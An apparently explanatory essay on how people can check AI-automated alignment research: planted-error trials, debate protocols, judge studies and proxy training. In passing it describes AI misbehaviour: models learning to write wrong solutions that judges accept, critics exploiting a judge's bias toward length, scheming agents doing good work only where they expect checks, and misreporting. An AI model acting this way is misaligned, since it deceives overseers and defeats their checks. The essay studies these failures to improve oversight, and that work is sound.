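The instructions given to an AI reviewer strongly affect how many errors it finds. Zubeldia and colleagues gave a coding agent the tools to run calculations and download papers, then asked it in one sentence to write a referee's report. The agent only read the astrophysics papers and replied, and it found 29% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and found 61%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper. The researchers' own system, which had to read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the agent. A developer should therefore require specific checks instead of just asking for criticism.

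False alarms are most common among mathematical objections. Across the stronger systems, Zubeldia and colleagues judged 30% of these objections to be false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Correct objections also take time to resolve. The researchers' system raised 106 points about 15 unaltered astrophysics papers. At that rate, someone would have to resolve about 7,000 points for 1,000 papers.

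Several models together find more errors than one. Nguyen and colleagues' best model found 72% of the errors, and six models together found 83%. In Litvak's trial, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. However, combining the models' results also combines their false alarms, and all the models can still miss the same error, which is more likely when a similar model wrote the paper.

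All these figures come from errors with a definite location or a known right answer. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and doubtful interpretations because these usually have no clear right answer. A reviewer that finds 80% of planted mistakes in equations and citations may do much worse at judging whether we can learn anything about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a small model.

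### Machine-checked proofs

When a computer checks a formal proof step by step, it catches any gap in the derivation, including an unchecked condition like the one in GPT-5's proof.

A proof can pass a computer's check even if the theorem doesn't establish what people need to know. Suppose an agent proves that a model never asserts anything that contradicts its internal record of the facts. The model could still mislead people with true statements. The "internal record" in the theorem may also correspond to nothing in the real network. And if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof can establish any conclusion.

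People therefore still have to review the definitions, assumptions and conclusion. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so the method saves a lot of work when researchers can state the question formally.

### Planted-error trials

Developers could also plant errors to measure how well their own review process catches them. Someone outside the review team alters some of the studies and keeps a list of the changes. The reviewers then examine all the studies without knowing which were altered. Afterwards, the organisers compare the reviewers' findings with the list and remove the planted errors so that none enters the safety assessment.

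The results give an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and also 20 real ones. They found 80% of the planted errors, so if they are equally good at finding real ones,

total real errors ≈ 20 / 0.8 = 25,

which leaves about 5 undetected. Fifty planted errors is a small sample. A detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89% would be consistent with finding 40 of them, so the number left could easily be anywhere from 3 to 10.

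The assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones matters much more. The trial would give the same result whether the 20 real errors reviewers found were 40% of the total, leaving 30 undetected, or 20%, leaving 80.

Planted errors seem to be easier to find than real ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych had 92 real mismatches and used GPT-5 to create 543 artificial ones. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial mismatches, while no model found more than 46.7% of the real ones. If GPT-5 had found 20 real mismatches in some body of research, we would estimate from its 70% score that it had missed about 9, but it would probably have missed at least 23. GPT-5 may have had an advantage on errors it had written itself. Models that did well on the artificial mismatches also tended to do well on the real ones, so planted errors are more useful for ranking reviewers than for estimating how many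 errors they miss.

The checker *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 planted errors, but these were invented citations and broken cross-references, which a program can find mechanically. When the checker examined real papers in full, an AI judge considered 60% of its top findings false alarms and only 14% clearly correct.

Making realistic errors is hard. Litvak's first errors were so easy to spot that the models found nearly all of them, and he made harder ones only by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that undermine a paper's main claims, had to avoid traces that would give the errors away. If someone changes a number in one table but not in the text, for instance, a reviewer can find the error just by noticing the inconsistency.

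Litvak considered correcting for differences between types of error. If reviewers catch only 10% of one type, one could assume that there are ten times as many as they found. But this fails for any type that they never catch, because they would find none however many there were. Automated alignment research may contain many such errors, since training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

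Bowkis and colleagues propose a more adversarial trial, in which a red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a blue team tries to find them with the help of other agents. The aim is to list the errors that each kind of review misses. Deliberately hidden errors may be harder to find than honest ones, in which case the calculation above would overestimate how many real errors remain. But the red team may also fail to think of the strange mistakes that agents make by accident.

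Someone else suggested a related test in 2025, in which AI safety researchers would review faulty research without knowing it was faulty. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find complicated ones. That person later concluded that the specific experiment mostly wouldn't work as designed, and has largely stopped working on it.

### Coverage-driven verification

A reader who works on testing "physical AI" argued that Bowkis and colleagues make some alignment research look harder to supervise than it is. In coverage-driven verification, engineers list the features of a situation that could affect the system's behaviour, run tests across combinations of those features, and record where the behaviour was acceptable.

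For an honesty test, the features might be five kinds of user, four levels of benefit from lying, three sets of tools and whether the model believes someone is monitoring it, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. If the developer tests 90 of them and the model is honest in every one, the developer still knows exactly which 30 are untested. If an agent had tested only easy situations, the developer could see that from the untested combinations, even if the average score was high.

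According to the reader, this replaces a single judgement about whether the model behaves well with something people can measure. Engineers can also test the checker itself, and people and AI systems can search together for features missing from the list. Once they find a specific failure, they can usually turn it into an ordinary test. The reader concluded that the set of tasks people cannot supervise is narrower than Bowkis and colleagues suggest, and that it consists mostly of cases where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

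The reader acknowledged that full coverage of the current list doesn't prove the list is complete, because the search for missing features never ends. The reader also acknowledged that the method doesn't help combine correlated evidence, helps only partly with choosing a research paradigm, and can't show whether a test is relevant to alignment. The argument assumes, as Bowkis and colleagues do, that the systems are not scheming.

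The claim is convincing for tests of observable behaviour, where the method could remove many careless errors. But the judgements that the reader excludes include the two that Bowkis and colleagues emphasise most, which are whether a test is relevant and how to combine correlated evidence. The method therefore leaves people with less work to judge unaided, but it doesn't make the hardest judgements easier.

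### Research contracts and compactification

All these checks take human time, so some people have proposed ways to make agents' work easier to check. The commenter who built the prototype tool for displaying agents' research organised it around a "contract" that specifies the hypothesis and what the agent must deliver. The commenter also considered adding replications by other agents and a "falsifier" agent that would try to refute each result.

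A contract would make it easier to notice that an agent had skipped part of the work or changed its hypothesis. But the tool's one-click script for repeating a study only reruns the agent's code, so it would repeat any mistake in that code. The commenter believed some of these features could work but still preferred an ordinary way of working with agents.

Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", which means condensing a body of research into a few new studies so that people have less to check. Developers could train agents to do this by scoring how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. For example, given a thousand papers on when models lie, an agent might design five new experiments that capture most of what the papers found. People could then replicate those five experiments carefully. If one failed to replicate, that would also cast doubt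 on all the papers whose conclusions it was meant to capture.

The score would need safeguards. The predicting agent might guess many of the conclusions from general knowledge, so developers would have to measure how much the new studies improve its predictions. An agent trained on the score might also learn to write the old conclusions into its new papers instead of designing experiments that support them. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification as an idea for future research and have not yet tested it.

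## Splitting hard judgements into parts that people can check

After replications, held-out tests and planted errors, people still have to make some judgements themselves, such as whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues mention that developers could try to improve these judgements directly by choosing and training the judges carefully, requiring agents to point out their important decisions, and having experts deliberate in a structured way. They doubt that these measures will be enough, because none of them removes the limits of human judgement.

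Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Most schemes split a hard question into easier ones and use people's answers to those to answer the original question. Developers could use the result to train an agent, or to check whether an agent trained on easier tasks has learned the harder one.

### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

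Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, proposed AI debate in 2018 with two others. One AI system answers a question, and another argues that the answer is wrong. The first system supports its answer with simpler claims. Its opponent attacks the weakest of these, and the first system supports that claim with even simpler ones. They continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human to judge, and training rewards the system that wins.

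*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The debate moves to a single step inside that function, then to a library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the change. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge must read to reach the right verdict, and finds that very little can be enough even for complex problems.

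Debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and that the judge decides the final claim correctly.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current AI system and combines the answers. This is slow, but the person and the copies together can answer harder questions than either could alone. Developers then train a new system to give the same answers directly, and the person uses copies of the new system to answer still harder questions. The scheme assumes that people can split questions well, recognise good answers to the parts and combine them correctly. If they can't, the next system learns to repeat their mistakes.

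Recursive reward modelling splits a hard evaluation into parts and gives people AI assistants to help check them. People first rate work they can judge unaided, and developers use the ratings to train the assistants. The assistants then help people rate harder work, developers use those ratings to train more capable assistants, and the process repeats. To judge a research paper, for example, a person might have one assistant check the statistics and another compare the code with the text. The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it, and that a person with good reports on the parts can rate the whole correctly.

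According to Bowkis and colleagues, all three schemes assume that a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

### A debate about a model organism

In an invented example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over whether a model-organism experiment shows that Agent N+1 is not scheming, with Alice answering yes and Bob no. Researchers trained a small model to hide a goal and built a detector that looks for signs of the goal in the model's internal activity. The detector worked in 95% of trials on the small model and found nothing in Agent N+1.

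Alice makes three supporting claims: that the detector works on the small model, that the researchers ran it properly on Agent N+1, and that a hidden goal in Agent N+1 would produce similar internal activity.

Bob first says that the researchers set the detector's alarm threshold higher for Agent N+1, so it was less likely to go off. Alice replies that the paper gives one threshold for both models. Bob answers that the code differs from the paper, and he names the line in the settings file. The judge opens the file and reads the number. If Bob is right, the experiment provides little evidence about Agent N+1, and the judge has found this out without expertise in detectors.

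If the threshold was the same after all, Bob questions whether the two models are alike. He says the small model got its goal from a few thousand documents written for the purpose, whereas Agent N+1 would have acquired one by itself during long training. Alice replies that the detector also worked on four other model organisms. Bob points out that the researchers gave all four their goals in the same way, and the judge confirms this from the records.

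The debate can't get much further. Alice and Bob now agree on every recorded fact, but not on whether the detector would respond in the same way to a goal that arises by accident. Nobody has a model as capable as Agent N+1 that is known to have acquired a hidden goal by accident, so neither debater can cite a result that settles this. Experts would also disagree about whether the detector would work. The judge has to pick a side, and training on that verdict teaches the debaters what this judge tends to believe.

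Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question can still be useful even if some parts are as hard to settle as this one, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Here the judge has at least ruled out a careless mistake and has a narrower question left to answer. How often this happens in alignment research is unknown.

### Putting the answers back together

The judge in this example would also do better to give a probability than to answer yes or no. But probabilities are harder to recombine. Suppose that a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and that each is 90% likely. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

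0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, the probability that they are all true could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if the claims are always true together or false together. It is 0% if each claim is false in a different tenth of the possible cases, because then every case has exactly one false claim.

Which mistakes are dangerous depends on whether the argument needs every claim to be true or only one of them, as in defence in depth.

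| How the ten claims are related | All ten are true | At least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always true or false together | 90% | 90% |
| 8% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten false, plus small independent risks | 74% | 92% |
| Independent | 35% | 99.99999999% |
| Exactly one is always false | 0% | 100% |

If the claims tend to fail together, treating them as independent makes an argument that needs all ten to be true look too weak, and an argument that needs only one to be true look far too strong. A developer therefore can't be cautious by always assuming that claims are independent, or by always assuming that they fail together.

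The uncertainty shrinks if people can be nearly sure of each part. If ten claims are each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is between 90% and 99%. People may be that sure of a number in a settings file, but they can hardly be that sure of how closely a small model resembles Agent N+1.

Debate usually treats an argument as a deduction, in which each claim is true or false and the conclusion follows if the claims are true. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that are connected in complicated ways. They conclude that existing debate schemes are not suitable for judging safety assessments.

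### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can also fail because nobody can find the weak claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. One debater, Alice, still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

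Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The example involves a dishonest debater, but an honest agent could produce something similar by defending a long research argument that contains a mistake neither it nor its critic can find. Debate would then reward the mistaken argument.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the question into claims.
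2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claims.
3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.

Alice scores points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more for larger errors. Suppose that one of ten claims is false and nobody, including Alice, can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. She then scores little, and her bad argument no longer wins.

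In the July 2026 version, Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false claims, so he can say that each of the ten claims is 90% likely and that there is no chance of all ten being true. This deals with part of the recombination problem but can require far more computation. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and the limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. Their results are therefore meant for arguments that split into only a few claims at each step.

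An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For an argument that needs all ten of its claims, ρ is 10, so a 10% chance of error in each claim could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. This is the 0% case in the table. For a majority vote among studies, two thirds of which support the conclusion, ρ is 4, so the same errors could make the conclusion wrong at most 40% of the time. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is less stable than it requires, but this is safer than accepting a wrong one.

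The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Bob can either dispute one of Alice's claims or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice says two thirds of the papers on a subject support her conclusion, when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or irrelevant. Bob then has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of them at random, and about a 94% chance after checking ten. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, he might have to check all 50 to find a single bad one. The protocol lets Bob win in this case by showing that her argument is too fragile.

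Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's answers but no information about how they reach them. Like earlier theory, theirs assumes that those answers are correct. If the papers share a flaw that the judge can't see, Bob can have any number of them checked and every one will pass. Better protocols would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, perhaps including the kinds of question they get wrong.

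### Trials with human and AI judges

Researchers can test whether debate helps human judges by asking non-experts questions whose answers experts already know. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as controlled nuclear fusion. In the main condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

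Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the person questioned it. Accuracy in this condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The debate result is encouraging, but 57.6% is a low score when guessing gives 50%. The percentages would fit a group of 92 people, which would make the margin of error about ten points either way. The improvement is probably real, but the final score could still be no better than guessing. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judges who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% were that confident.

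AI judges benefited less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so capable that the judge can't follow them. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the agent that reviews a paper shares a misconception with the agent that wrote it, a debate between them won't help the judge notice it.

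An earlier trial produced higher scores on more familiar questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. An agent that is trying to help would give the answer it believes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage, and reports no known public trial in which an oversight scheme had beaten consulting a leading model that was free to give its own answer. The 2026 trial does not fill this gap, since its adviser also had to argue for an assigned answer. Comparing debate with a model that answers freely matters most for research by agents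 that aren't scheming, because developers need to know whether debate exposes sincere mistakes. An adviser told to argue for a falsehood is a poor model of an agent that is sincerely mistaken.

### Training with a critic

In those trials, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI system's verdicts as the reward.) The judge saw only the solution in one version, and also saw a critique in another. The model learned to write critiques by being rewarded when the judge rejected a solution.

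Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, although its rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The lasting accuracy is more important than the extra two points because, on a task with no answer key, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

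The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debaters probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could see the exploitation because they knew the correct answers. In a debate about whether a model organism resembles Agent N+1, nobody would know the correct answer, so a critic might learn to exploit a judge's bias without anyone noticing.

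### Can evaluation keep up with the research?

More hopeful researchers reply that AI labour for evaluation will grow along with the work to be evaluated. If agents can write a thousand papers, other agents can spend as much effort reviewing them. Each generation of AI would only have to judge the work of a slightly more capable successor, and people would only have to judge the first generation's work directly.

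Carlsmith supports part of this reply. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated each one. Human experts might similarly be unable to evaluate superhuman research. But Carlsmith is concerned only with evaluating research at the level of top human experts, which he thinks should be substantially easier. Developers could also run a few very expensive evaluations, with large teams of AI systems working for a long time, and train cheaper systems to imitate the verdicts.

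The reply holds only if additional reviewers find errors that earlier ones missed. Suppose there are 100 errors, 20 of which no copy of the agent can recognise, and each review catches half of the remaining recognisable ones. Four reviews leave 25 errors, and six more remove only about 5 of those. Further reviews by the same agent would remove almost none of the rest, because it can't recognise them.

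In the trial by Carro and colleagues, AI panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When seven copies of one model discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often (16.5% of cases) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8%) than right ones (11.1%). The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped. It does suggest that a developer would gain more from different evaluators than from extra copies of the same one.

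Evaluators also have to keep up with the models they evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Small steps between generations would limit this effect, but two models can be close in general ability and still differ in the skill a particular evaluation requires. For instance, an evaluator that has learned to catch invented facts may be no better at noticing flattery.

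Finally, someone has to establish that the first evaluators are good, which is hardest for judgements that experts disagree on. More labour can sometimes turn such a judgement into an experiment. In the debate about the detector, agents could give hundreds of small models hidden goals in many different ways and record when the detector fails. If it fails whenever a goal arises gradually, anyone can check the evidence that Bob was right. If it works every time, Alice's case is much stronger, but someone must still judge whether Agent N+1 could differ from all of those models in a way that matters.

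## Training on checkable tasks and trusting the skill to carry over

Scalable oversight tries to help people judge work on hard tasks directly. Developers could instead train an agent on related tasks that people can already check, and hope that it becomes good at the hard tasks too.

### An easier task that stands in for the real one

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the work the developer wants done, from the training proxy, which is an easier substitute. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A developer can grade these predictions by running the tests, so training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's work.

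There is some reason to expect skill at predicting the results of honesty tests to carry over to designing new ones, since both tasks require anticipating how models behave. An agent that predicts well may have learned what leads a model to lie, or it may have learned only what the existing tests reward. If those tests reward a confident tone, for example, the agent can predict scores accurately and then treat confidence as a sign of honesty in the tests it designs. Prediction is therefore a good proxy only if the existing tests measure honesty well.

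The approach needs three claims to be true:

1. Success on the proxy indicates success on the true task. An agent that predicts test results well also designs good honesty experiments.
2. This link survives deployment. It still holds when the agent studies new models, which may lie in ways that the old tests never covered.
3. Performance itself survives deployment. The agent does not get worse at either task when the models and questions differ from those in training.

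An agent that predicts whether models will pass honesty tests can stay accurate after the tests stop measuring honesty. If new models learn to pass the old tests while lying, the agent could correctly predict every pass, but its accuracy would no longer show that it understands honesty.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about deployment than about the original link, partly because developers can keep training an agent on data from its deployment (online learning). This should help keep the predictions accurate, because every new test result is another marked example. It does less to preserve the link, since more results from a flawed test do not reveal the flaw.

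### Why the transfer is hard to measure

The developer has to judge the experiments that the agent designs to find out whether the skill has carried over. But people judge such experiments unreliably, which is why the developer trained the agent on checkable tasks instead. If the developer could judge the experiments well, it could train the agent to design them directly.

Training on a proxy might still save money. A developer might be able to afford long, careful debates about 100 experiment designs, but not about the 100,000 that training requires. The developer could instead train the agent on predictions and use the 100 debates to check whether the agent's designs had improved. This check works only if the debates' verdicts are correct.

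The alternative is to understand models' generalisation well enough to predict the transfer without observing it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest combining learning theory with studies of models' internal workings, and list this as an open problem.

### Judging the process that produced the research

Carlsmith is more optimistic about learning how agents generalise. He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. People usually do some of both. They trust a colleague's research partly because they have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get it right.

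For an AI agent, evidence about the process comes largely from its behaviour on other tasks. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Carlsmith imagines doing this on a huge scale, with automated tests that place agents in a very wide range of situations and other agents that look for patterns in the results. He thinks such tests could be extremely powerful if no agent is manipulating the evidence, even when researchers understand little about what happens inside the model.

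Developers can't infer from a scheming agent's good work on checkable tasks that it will do good work on other tasks, because it could do good work where it expects someone to check and bad work elsewhere. In practice, they can rule out scheming only by relying on an earlier safety assessment, which may be wrong.

The inference can also fail when the agent isn't scheming, because its record includes only tasks that somebody could check. If an agent makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen checkable tasks, its error rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 0.3%. This is weak evidence about its error rate on tasks that are hard to check, where training may have rewarded persuasive answers and where Greenblatt saw most of the misreporting.

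Developers therefore need to test the agent on problems they know the answers to but did not reward it for solving in training. Doing well on these is better evidence that the agent's skill carries over to tasks they can't check than a good record on ordinary checkable work.

### Two sources of known answers

One source of checkable tasks is research that people completed after the agent's training data ended. The agent gets the question and the evidence available at the time, and the developer compares its conclusions with what the researchers later found. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a finished project, then measuring how well it continues the work compared with people.

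Testing models on research completed after their training cut-off would allow a direct comparison of training proxies. A developer could train one copy of a model to predict honesty-test results and another to find errors in code, then test both on the same completed research. If the first copy did much better, that would be evidence that its training task was the better proxy. Bowkis and colleagues point out that more completed research is available for testing weaker models with earlier cut-off dates.

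The other source is work that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Suppose a developer trains one agent on non-experts' approval of its work in cryptography, and another on a proxy. Expert cryptographers then mark both agents' work. The non-experts stand in for people supervising research beyond their ability, and the experts supply the answers that nobody will have in the real case. Carlsmith suggests similar trials for more conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or have agents forecast events in a simulated civilisation and then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

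Both sources consist of questions that somebody could settle. These may be easier than, or different in kind from, the question of whether an experiment on a small model applies to one more capable than any before it. Experts can also share a bias, and an agent that had learned that bias would then get full marks.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

There is good evidence that models can learn to predict research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 newer ones. At least one idea in each test pair came out after the model's training data ended, and the system could search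 only for papers from before that date.

Training raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Other leading models of the time did little better than 50%, even with the same search tool. The researchers showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if it chose the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so scores near 50% may reflect some skill.

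The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts per pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have raised the experts' score to 27. The sample is small, but it supports the case for training on outcomes, because the model could learn to predict results from the results themselves but could hardly have learned to do so from these experts' approval.

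It is less clear what the model learned. Wen and colleagues tested 289 features that might have served as shortcuts, such as whether an idea was more specialised. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. It therefore did not depend entirely on any one of these shortcuts, though the researchers could not rule out others. A model trained to write out its reasoning before answering did no better than the untrained model. The version that did improve gave only an answer, so a reviewer had no reasoning to check.

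The system also got 63.6% right on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had put into practice. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished work. A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that specially trained small models could match or beat frontier models at the same kind of task. The study did not test whether the models' predictions improved a research agent's ideas.

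*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to the proxy proposed by Bowkis and colleagues. It asks models to predict whether fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) will make another model misbehave. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The test questions are about the five most capable models, which don't appear in the training questions, so a forecaster has to predict the behaviour of stronger models from that of weaker ones. This imitates part of the step from Agent N to Agent N+1.

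Frontier models were not naturally good at these forecasts. But signals from the forecasting method helped an AI classifier remove problematic training data more accurately, so the skill was useful for at least one other task. It is still unknown whether learning to forecast misalignment would help an agent invent a good new test for it.

### From predicting results to designing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run takes more skill than predicting a result. Researchers call this skill taste, and several recent benchmarks try to measure it. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a passing threshold for each result, estimated the probability that the result would pass, and ranked the experiments. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments and judged the results.

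Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the total if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by always giving the pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, did about as well. The agents' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

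Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low on average, while the other four models gave probabilities that were too high. A developer could correct a consistent bias like this when results keep arriving, but not for a forecast that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, because it would have no comparable set of outcomes.

Kanke's results also provide a rough check of whether models that do better at the proxy task, forecasting experiments, also do better at the true task, designing them. When all six models forecast the same experiments, the four larger ones scored between 0.179 and 0.192, and the two smaller ones 0.205 and 0.216 (lower is better). AI judges rated about three in five of the larger models' proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the smaller models. The two skills seem to go together, but perhaps only because stronger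 models do most things better, in which case training a model on forecasts might not improve its designs.

A forecast can also be correct when the experiment is uninformative. The AI reviewers considered the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed their thresholds, and informative in half of the sound experiments that failed. An agent that could choose its own experiments and was rewarded only for accurate forecasts might learn to choose ones with obvious results.

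Better prediction seems to help when every experiment produces a score. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted which changes to an AI system would work best. Giving them knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting increased the best gain of an automated research process by 15.8%. Knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%, so some of the knowledge carried over.

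Agents can now also outperform experts at choosing experiments of this kind. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts direct the same coding agent on eight AI research problems. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach comparable scores, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. An agent trying to find out whether a model is honest would not get such feedback after each attempt.

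Models do worse when feedback takes longer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) froze the research literature at 2025 and compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work researchers published in 2026. Models found many of the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. A proposal that nobody pursued might still be good, but in blind review, experts also rated the AI proposals lower. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so reviewers who judge research partly by how well it reads could overrate them.

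Developers could avoid the gap between prediction and design by training on designs directly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to plan the best first experiment for an alignment research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of an expert critic, so the training signal is another model's opinion of the plan. An AI critic may be a poor substitute for an expert. Kanke cites an Anthropic study of AI safety proposals in which automated judges matched experts' preferences little better than chance.

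### Will broad training be enough?

Some people expect the problem to shrink as developers train models on more kinds of checkable task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this case in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compares this training with the early history of language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had specifically taught it, such as continuing a numerical pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

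Developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that models already generalise substantially from tasks people can verify to tasks they can't. He still has some doubt about work like planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He is almost certain that AI will eventually manage such work, but acknowledges that the skill might carry over only partly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him but adds that models tend to do worse on tasks they weren't trained on.

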